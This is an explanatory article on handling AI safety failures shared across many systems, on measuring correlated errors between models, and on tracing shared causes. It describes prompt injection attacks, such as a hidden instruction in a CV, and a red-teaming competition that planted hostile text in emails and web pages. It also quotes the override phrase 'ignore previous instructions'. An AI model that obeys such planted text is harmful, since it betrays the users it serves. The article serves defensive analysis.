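# Handling failures shared by a class of AI systems separately from the review of each system

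## What it means to handle shared failures separately

Some safety failures in artificial intelligence (AI) recur in products from many developers for the same reason. Regulators and developers can deal with such a failure in the review of each product where it appears, or they can handle it separately by deciding once what every affected product must do about it and then holding each product to that decision. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices have long used the separate approach for part of their work.

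A failure in January 2026 affected a single product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and only Microsoft had to repair it. Copilot Chat is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. Companies can label emails as confidential to keep the assistant away from them, but because of a coding error it summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft corrected the fault with a "configuration update" for customers worldwide. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) dates the fix to February.

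Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads as data contains instructions that the model then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a large language model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. This can happen because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it, without separating instructions from data. Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that no measure will ever prevent it completely.

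Every developer that builds on language models has this problem. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers by placing hostile text in emails, web pages, code files and similar sources. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts, with at least one against every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier contest that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on assistants built on 22 models. If Google strengthens its model, the other developers' models remain just as exposed.

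### Terms

A *model* is the trained network, such as a large language model. An *AI system* is a model together with the instructions, tools and software through which people use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of what surrounds the model. This distinction helps to locate a fault. The Copilot fault was in the software that selected emails for the model to read, so another system built on the same model would not have inherited it. Prompt injection exploits how the model itself handles text, so every system built on that model starts out exposed. A *release* is one version of a model or AI system that a developer makes available for use. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which were both included in the Gray Swan competition, are two releases.

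A *class* is a group of AI systems that a regulator or standards body treats together because they share a feature relevant to safety. For this purpose, assistants that read outside text and can act through tools would form a class, but assistants that were merely sold in the same year would not.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way of going wrong, and it covers all the incidents that the same fix would prevent. A doctored CV and an email that makes an assistant hide an urgent deadline harm their victims differently, but both are prompt injection and so fall under one failure mode. Prompt injection does not fit the definition exactly, because it has no complete fix, but the same restrictions on a system would limit all such incidents. A *shared failure* is a failure mode that occurs in many systems of a class for a common reason. If two systems go wrong in the same way by coincidence, a joint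 remedy has no common cause to address.

A *general rule* is a requirement that a law, regulation, standard or code sets once for a whole class of AI systems. In an *individual review*, a regulator, an auditor or the system's developer examines one system, before or after release.

### The division of work

Handling shared failures separately means dividing the work between the general rule and the review of each system. It takes four steps, and prompt injection can illustrate each one.

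1. Recognise the shared failure. Somebody has to notice that incidents in different systems have one cause. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios, which they take as a sign of weaknesses in the way developers train models to follow instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, is more guarded. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, shared weaknesses are only a potential explanation. The caution is reasonable, because competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and this may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

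2. Settle it once for the class. A body with authority over the class decides what an adequate response is. An older attack on websites, SQL injection, shows how well this can go. There, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Programmers found a way of writing database queries (parameterised queries) that makes it impossible for the database to treat the input as a command, and after a decade of breaches better defaults made the attack rare. Prompt injection has no equivalent, so a general rule would have to limit the damage. David C favours a principle that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, the system should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to powerful tools while it does so.

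3. Apply the result in each individual review. The reviewer does not reopen the question of whether language models confuse data with instructions. Two checks remain, whether the system belongs to the class and whether it satisfies the rule. A chatbot that reads nothing except its user's own questions, and has no tools, would fall outside the class.

4. Leave to the individual review only what is particular to the system. For prompt injection this means the tools that the assistant can call, and the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. It also means whether the owner can live with the risk that remains. David C holds that where the owner cannot, a language model may be the wrong choice altogether. Two assistants can meet the same rule and still come out differently here, if one books meeting rooms and the other pays invoices.

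### Where the practice comes from

Regulators in other fields already make this division. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a programme for *generic issues*, which are safety problems that affect two or more facilities, and assesses them separately from the facilities' licences. Aviation authorities certify the design of an aircraft once, and when they find an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, they order the same correction for all of them. For many types of medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration sets "special controls" that each new device of that type must meet.

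Writers on AI governance have borrowed heavily from the nuclear case, but mostly for purposes other than handling shared failures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, and international bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Domestic safety regulation is a relatively new theme. Researchers who take it up study the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Federal Aviation Administration as possible models, and draw lessons about risk thresholds, safety culture, external oversight, liability and incident reporting. Hatz does not list the separate treatment of generic problems among the lessons, which is a little surprising because it is the part of nuclear practice that most closely fits a problem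 like prompt injection.

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, that it develops far faster than nuclear technology did, and that private companies dominate it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from it that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For shared failures, the difference in speed probably matters most. A regulator that spends several years on a generic reactor problem can expect the same reactors to still be running afterward, but an AI regulator can't count on the same models still being in use.

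### Reliance on a few models

The question has become pressing because many products now depend on a few models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of users. The report describes these models as single points of failure, because a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues also note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share vulnerabilities, in which case using models from different developers may give less protection than one would hope. They are more tentative about this than about common dependence, and how often the models' errors coincide needs to be measured.

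Delay makes the problem worse. Fixing a weakness after deployment is expensive because it disrupts the services that run on the model. Legislatures typically take years to pass a major law, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

### The case for the division

The simplest argument for handling shared failures separately is that it avoids repeated work. Suppose three hundred companies build assistants on one model. If each investigated why the model follows planted instructions, the inquiries would mostly repeat one another, and most would go badly because outsiders lack the developer's knowledge of the model's training and internal tests. A single inquiry with access to that knowledge could do better than all of them.

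A general rule also helps ensure equal treatment. Without one, each reviewer decides how much exposure to prompt injection is tolerable, and two nearly identical assistants may get opposite decisions. Careful developers can also be at a disadvantage because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. A requirement on the whole class removes that disadvantage, provided that the authorities enforce it on everyone.

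The strongest consideration, to my mind's eye of any single reviewer, is visibility.

A reviewer who examines one system sees only that system's incidents and cannot tell from them whether other systems share the cause. The Gray Swan competition had 63 nearly identical attacks across nine models, or about seven per model, few enough that a reviewer of any one model could mistake them for oddities. Attacks also succeeded even though most scenarios required the assistant's final answer to give the user no hint of the attack, so a system's own users may have nothing to report. After the competition, each partner developer received the attack data for its own models and for openly downloadable ones. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full set, so they could make comparisons across developers that no single developer could.

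### The case against it

A general rule can hide large differences between systems. Every model in the competition failed at least once, but the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. These rates are a poor guide to security in ordinary use, because the attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They are more useful for comparing models, and CAISI stresses how sharply the models differed.

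Attacks transfer unevenly between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models and found that those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time elsewhere, although there were only 44 of them. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. It is therefore true that the whole class is vulnerable, but knowing this does little to help a hospital choose between two assistants. Shared failures can still be handled separately, as long as the individual review measures how vulnerable each system is and reviewers don't treat compliance with the rule as sufficient.

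The other objection, that a mistake in a general rule affects every system at once, is harder to answer. A rule might, for example, require all assistants to block known attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on such filters, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Every assistant could then pass its review while remaining open to the same reworded attack, and the rule would have contributed to the shared failure. Security specialists could easily write such a rule in good faith, since, by David C's account, many of them assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection and can be fixed in much the same way. Separate reviews would repeat a good deal of work, but the reviewers would be less likely to all make the same error.

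## Measuring whether AI systems fail together

Two AI systems fail independently if knowing that one failed on an input doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it too. To get the chance that both fail, we can then multiply their separate failure rates. If each fails on 0.5% of inputs, both should fail on 0.0025% of them, or 25 in a million. If they fail together much more often than that, their errors are correlated.

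Anyone who relies on one system to catch another's mistakes needs to know whether the two tend to make the same ones. Suppose a hospital has a second model check the first one's summaries of patient records, and each model goes wrong on 0.5% of records. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss one bad summary in 200. If the checker tends to fail on the same records as the first model, it could miss half of them. Regulators also need to know whether errors coincide, because errors that coincide across a whole class of systems are evidence of a shared failure.

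### Hard inputs

Errors can coincide even when no developer has copied from another. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for ordinary computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the majority output is used. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each input has a probability θ (theta) that a randomly chosen system fails on it, which is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

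Take one input and pick two systems at random. Each fails with probability θ, and picking the first does not affect the second, so both fail with probability θ². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[ ] is an average over inputs, and Var(θ) measures how much θ varies across inputs. The first term on the right is the joint failure rate for independent systems. The second is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts, and exactly as common only if every input is equally hard.

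The difference can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. The average θ is 0.005, so a typical system fails on 0.5% of inputs, as in the example at the start. But the average of θ² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the two systems fail together on 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent.

A vote does not help in this example. A majority vote of three systems fails when at least two of them fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. At θ = 0.5 that is also 0.5, so the vote fails as often as a single system. If the three systems failed independently, voting would cut the failure rate from 0.5% to about 0.0075%. Where θ is above 0.5, a vote does worse than one system, so Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

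Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* considers developers who use two different methods. Each input then has one value of θ for each method, and the covariance of the two values replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If they are not, joint failures should in principle become rarer. People who use AI models from different companies hope for the same effect, but only data can show whether different inputs are hard for those models.

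These averages assume that inputs arrive at random from ordinary use. An attacker instead searches for inputs with a high θ. The prompt injections that worked on several models in the Gray Swan competition would barely change an average over millions of ordinary emails, so the highest values of θ matter more than the mean for deliberate attacks.

### Testing programs for independence

In the 1980s, computer science professors Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss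 the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have weeded out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so bad habits shared by students at one university do not seem to explain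 these faults.

Knight and Leveson were careful to limit their conclusion to the program they had studied. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped with software for writing, running and correcting code. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and gave each the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs, as in the first experiment.

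The test of independence is also the same. It compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that their individual failure rates would produce by chance. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the failure rates of the N programs. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is a sum with one term for each program: the chance that this program fails and all the others succeed. What remains is the chance that two or more fail:

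P_m = 1 − P₀ − P₁

For the 48 programs P_m is 0.00011536, so over a million inputs independence predicts 115.36 coincident failures. Ron and colleagues counted 429. Such a count varies somewhat by luck, with a standard deviation of √(T × P_m × (1 − P_m)), where T is the number of inputs. Here that is about 10.74. The z-statistic is the excess over the prediction, measured in standard deviations:

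z = (429 − 115.36) / 10.74 = 29.20

If the programs were independent, z would be more than 2.576 from zero in only about 1% of experiments. A value of 29.20 therefore effectively rules out independence, as did the 100.51 that Knight and Leveson obtained. Shape of Code points out that the method relies on an approximation that works poorly when failures are very rare, but the gap between prediction and result is far too wide for this to matter.

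The z-statistic is useful for detecting whether errors are correlated, but it is a poor measure of how strongly, because it grows with the number of inputs. The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, 429 to 115.36, is also flawed because one very poor program inflates the expected count. That program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others make up roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The 17 programs written in Rust, which do not include it, had 419 coincident failures, compared with the 4.91 expected if failures were independent.

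Ron and colleagues had hoped that using different languages, agents and models would make the programs fail differently, but it did so only to a limited extent. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different agents gave a similar result.

Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The researchers consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

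The means overstate the benefit of voting. One very poor program contributes about 218 of the single-program mean of 387.44, and two sound partners will always outvote it. Without that program, the mean would be about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting it.

The failures that remained after voting seem to come mainly from a single shared mistake. No group failed more than 419 times, and 419 is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages, which suggests that one block of inputs makes many programs fail. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 failed on this block, θ for those inputs would be 18/48, or 0.375, and the voting formula gives a failure rate of about 32% for a group of three, which is very close to the share of groups that did fail. Voting therefore handled errors peculiar to one program well, but it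 handled shared errors poorly, and those are the errors a general rule would be meant to address.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The missile programs show only whether failures coincide. Two models can also give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, so whether their wrong answers match provides extra information.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models in each of two large public collections of test results. For the questions that both models got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. One collection, from the AI platform Hugging Face, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm leaderboard, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. The count excludes questions that both models got right, because accurate models agree on those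 simply by being accurate.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so if two models both answered wrongly and picked at random, they would choose the same option one third of the time. The models tested did so 60% of the time on average. The Hugging Face questions mostly have nine wrong options, and the average agreement there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

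They then used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with one characteristic of a pair of models while the others stay fixed. They added a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. For this dataset, the regression's outcome is the correlation between the two models' differences from human ratings.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
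|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The last row is the sum of three regression coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two. Sharing a company or architecture clearly matters on Hugging Face, where the models are open and many derive from the same few originals. On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, high accuracy is associated with about six times as much extra agreement as sharing a company is. If this pattern holds for newer models, the best systems from rival companies may make more similar errors than their weaker predecessors did.

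Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors would affect job applicants. They had up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, so the 20% may not all be error, but the result shows that applying to 20 firms can add little to an applicant's chances when the firms' models rank applicants similarly.

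Shared errors also affect the review of individual systems, because developers and researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In the Helm data, a grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the grader's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of grader and model against answers known to be correct.

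The comparison with random guessing has a weakness, which Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If a question has one nearly right answer and two absurd ones, two careful models that both get it wrong will pick the nearly right one, even if they have no other flaw in common. A fairer baseline would account for how tempting each wrong answer is.

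### Correcting for tempting answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built such a baseline. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they compared every answer one model gave to a question with every answer the other gave to it. They excluded comparisons in which both answers were right, then calculated the share of the rest in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

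The share to expect by chance depends on how often each model is wrong, p₁ and p₂, and on how likely two wrong answers are to be the same:

expected = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h

The fraction in brackets is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, and Tieman and Markou estimated it from the other 36 models. A question with one very tempting wrong answer thus has a high h. The corrected measure is

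κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

so that κ is 0 at the chance level and 1 if the models always share their wrong answers. To take invented numbers, suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and h is 0.5. The bracket is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11, and the expected share is 0.056. If the observed share is 0.20, κ is about 0.15.

Because h comes from the other models, a wrong answer they all tend to choose counts as chance and mostly drops out of κ. This makes κ useful for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but less useful to a regulator looking for a weakness of the entire class, which would raise the baseline along with the observed figure. The other factor in the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so if some questions are much harder than others, κ will still rise for the reason Eckhardt and Lee identified.

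Tieman and Markou investigated whether they could predict κ from ordinary text, without giving the models any test. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then repeated the comparison with the characters in scrambled order, to remove the effect of how often each character occurs. The remainder is their estimate of how differently two models construct text.

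Pairs that differed more on this measure had fewer correlated failures. The association was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how much their texts differed in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval for the individual benchmark excluded zero on only four. Average κ was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, which is still above chance.

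The effect is real but modest. An association of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation that remains after the controls. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without that step, and with only accuracy held fixed, the association was +0.101, which is in the wrong direction. Tieman and Markou leave to later work whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. Their method could help a buyer shortlist a second model to act as a check, but the buyer would still have to test the two together.

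### Does a shared provider matter?

If knowing which company made a model were a good way to predict its errors, regulators could conveniently sort systems into classes by supplier. Kim and colleagues found some support for this, but an experiment with simulated financial trading did not.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the value and sells when it is above. Ross and colleagues subtracted the part of each model's orders that this gap explained and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more their remainders correlated. Whether the two models came from the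 same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on the measure of capability, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

They also show why correlation limits what a large number of systems can achieve. If N traders each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their mean is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In Ross and colleagues' data, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would have cut the variance only by about half. They conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main source of correlated behaviour.

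The conflict with Kim and colleagues is smaller than it looks, partly because the sample is small. The models that Ross and colleagues list come from four companies, with two from each, so it appears that only three of their 21 pairs shared a provider. Three pairs could easily be too few to reveal an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found. The 21 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in six of them. Tieman and Markou account for this by treating models as the unit of sampling, which gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

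The two groups also measured different things in different populations of models. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. The remainders in the trading experiment may not be errors, because a model may have good reasons to respond to a trend or an analyst's view. The Hugging Face collection contains many models built on the same base, while the trading experiment compared a few models of very different sizes, including two from Meta that are more than a generation apart. Models from the same company therefore have a great deal in common in the Hugging Face collection, but perhaps rather little in the trading experiment.

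Correlation can also come from outside the models. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues let their models trade in a simulated market where every trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the asset's value was 25% to 30% lower than it appeared. When only language models traded, prices strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as in a market of random traders. The same text misled every trader, and using models from different suppliers would not have removed that shared influence.

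The two studies agree that more capable models err or act more alike. In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. A reviewer would be unwise to assume that systems built on different companies' models fail independently, or that systems built on one company's models always fail together.

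### What correlation cannot show

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they share no facts or methods, a problem that is not limited to Spiro's figure. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters working independently each sensibly give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, both have an error of 0.6. Because the same outcome is used to calculate both errors, the correlation is higher when events are hard to predict. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were, although it is hard to say how much.

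An ambiguous specification can have a similar effect. Two of the conditions in the missile program require comparing angles, but the specification leaves unclear whether to use the inside or outside angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it occasionally does with the rounding that the specification prescribes. Some programs written with a Gemini model failed because they used the angle that the reference program did not. If two programs follow the same reasonable interpretation of an unclear instruction and the reference program follows a different one, the test records a coincident failure. The remedy is to rewrite the instruction, not to impose a new requirement on everyone who builds such programs.

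The main shared mistake in that experiment, however, was wrong on any reading of the specification. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which seems to place too little blame on the programs. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, had corrected flaws in their specification that an earlier experiment exposed, and they believed that none of the common faults in their 1986 results came from ambiguity. Some of their students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and others had forgotten one way in which three points can lie on a line. Even so, according to Shape of Code, no known published study has tested how much a common specification contributes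 to common mistakes. A study could test this by giving different groups of agents separately written specifications of the same task.

Wrong answer keys are probably the most troublesome case for AI benchmarks. If 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, two perfect models would each score 98%. Both would give the true answer to those 20 questions and be marked wrong, so they would agree on 100% of their apparent errors. Weaker models also make many real mistakes, which makes these false errors a smaller share of their total. Agreement on errors would therefore rise with accuracy even if better models had no weakness in common, and this could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement in Kim and colleagues' data. The trading experiment is less open to this objection because it has no answer key, but it is also much smaller.

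When systems' failures are correlated, someone therefore has to read a sample of the inputs on which they failed, check the expected answers, and set aside ambiguous questions. If the correlation remains, the errors are real, but one cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the systems learned them from the same data, inherited them from one base model, or acquired them through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

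## Tracing a shared failure to a common cause

Suppose AI assistants in five hospitals all overstate the safe dose of the same drug. If all five run on one model that learned the wrong dose in training, every other product built on that model is suspect, and the developer has to correct the model. If they run on different models but look up doses in the same commercial database, the database's other customers are at risk, and retraining the models would not fix the error.

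A correlation measured on five systems covers only those five. A regulator who also knows the *common cause*, the one feature that makes the systems fail alike, can work out which other systems will fail, including unreleased ones, and which fix will work for all of them. The main candidates are shared training data, the training objective, the architecture, distillation, and shared tools or suppliers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

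### Grouping incidents by their fix

An investigator first has to decide which incidents belong together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail. The definition is sensible but hard to use early on, when the investigator doesn't yet know the mechanism.

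*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the same-fix definition of a failure mode into a practical test. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if one specific measure would detect or prevent both. The measure must be something an engineer could implement. "Be more careful" does not count, because it would supposedly prevent almost all incidents and so put almost all of them in one group.

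Li and colleagues needed this test because they wanted to tell developers when to stop testing. They calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session reveals a new failure mode, which requires deciding whether each failure is new. They tried the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. A language model acting as judge found failures in 738 of them and described the main failure in each, along with a fix. Grouping the descriptions by similarity gave 538 failure modes, or fewer than 1.4 failures per mode. When a language model instead sorted the failures by whether the same fix would prevent them, there were 451 modes. When a session could contain several failure modes, the number rose to 1,473.

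The last figure is higher partly because it covers more failures, but 538 and 451 both come from grouping the same failures, so the boundaries between groups clearly depend on who or what draws them. The lower count could have been lower still if Li and colleagues had not first divided the failures into eight broad clusters, because the model could merge failures only within a cluster. Coding agents may fail in hundreds of ways, or both methods may have split failures too finely. One could find out by implementing some of the proposed fixes and rerunning the sessions.

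A judge model adds another uncertainty because it may share the mistakes of a system from the same model family, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also warns. Even deciding whether a session failed is difficult. A second model from the same family as Li and colleagues' judge agreed with their reference labels in only 81.56% of sessions.

The criterion can also group failures with different causes when the fix is broad. Better testing before release would catch most software defects, so a loose reading of the criterion would make them all one failure mode. Li and colleagues deal with this by telling the judge to name the defect itself wherever possible, rather than the failure to notice it. The problem is harder across different systems. Removing an assistant's ability to make payments would stop losses from both prompt injection and misread invoices, which have different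 causes. The criterion is good for sorting incidents by what to do about them, but predicting which other systems will fail still requires knowing the cause.

### Shared training data

Developers train models on much of the same public text, so a false statement that many websites repeat can end up in many models. If this is why several models give the same wrong answer, a model trained without the statement should not give that answer. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the statement. That would be very expensive for a large language model, and outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training data contains.

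*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with three pools of 20 image classifiers that read handwritten digits. Classifiers in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting values. The middle pool also varied the training procedure and how training images were selected and altered, and the most varied pool added differences in architecture. The researchers counted how many distinct manipulated images it took to fool a given share of each pool. With the smallest manipulations, fooling the pool with different architectures took substantially more images than fooling either of the other two.

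Varying the data therefore seems to have helped less than varying the architecture. But although the classifiers saw different images, all 60 learned from the same collection of digits, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection data from different sources would give. The results also may not apply to language models, which are very different from digit classifiers.

### Training that rewards guessing

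Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, a failure known as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to two stages of training that nearly all developers use. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model that has learned to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. In the second, post-training, developers refine the model's behaviour, often to reduce hallucination.

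For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They imagine a yes/no exam in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random from the set of all plausible errors, E. The base model passes a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let err_IIV be the share of statements that the model misjudges (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and err the share of errors in the text it generates. Then

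err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it passes and the total that the training text gives them.

The bound follows from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it passes an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all the valid statements it rejects have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. If they were more common than that in the training text, the remaining probability goes to errors, unless the model gives too much to the statements it passes, which δ measures. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the exam.

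Birthdays are a good example because no pattern in the data helps a model work them out. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements and δ is close to zero, at least 0.200 − 0.003, or 19.7%, of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. They also arrive at a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023): if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

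This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead lost c points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

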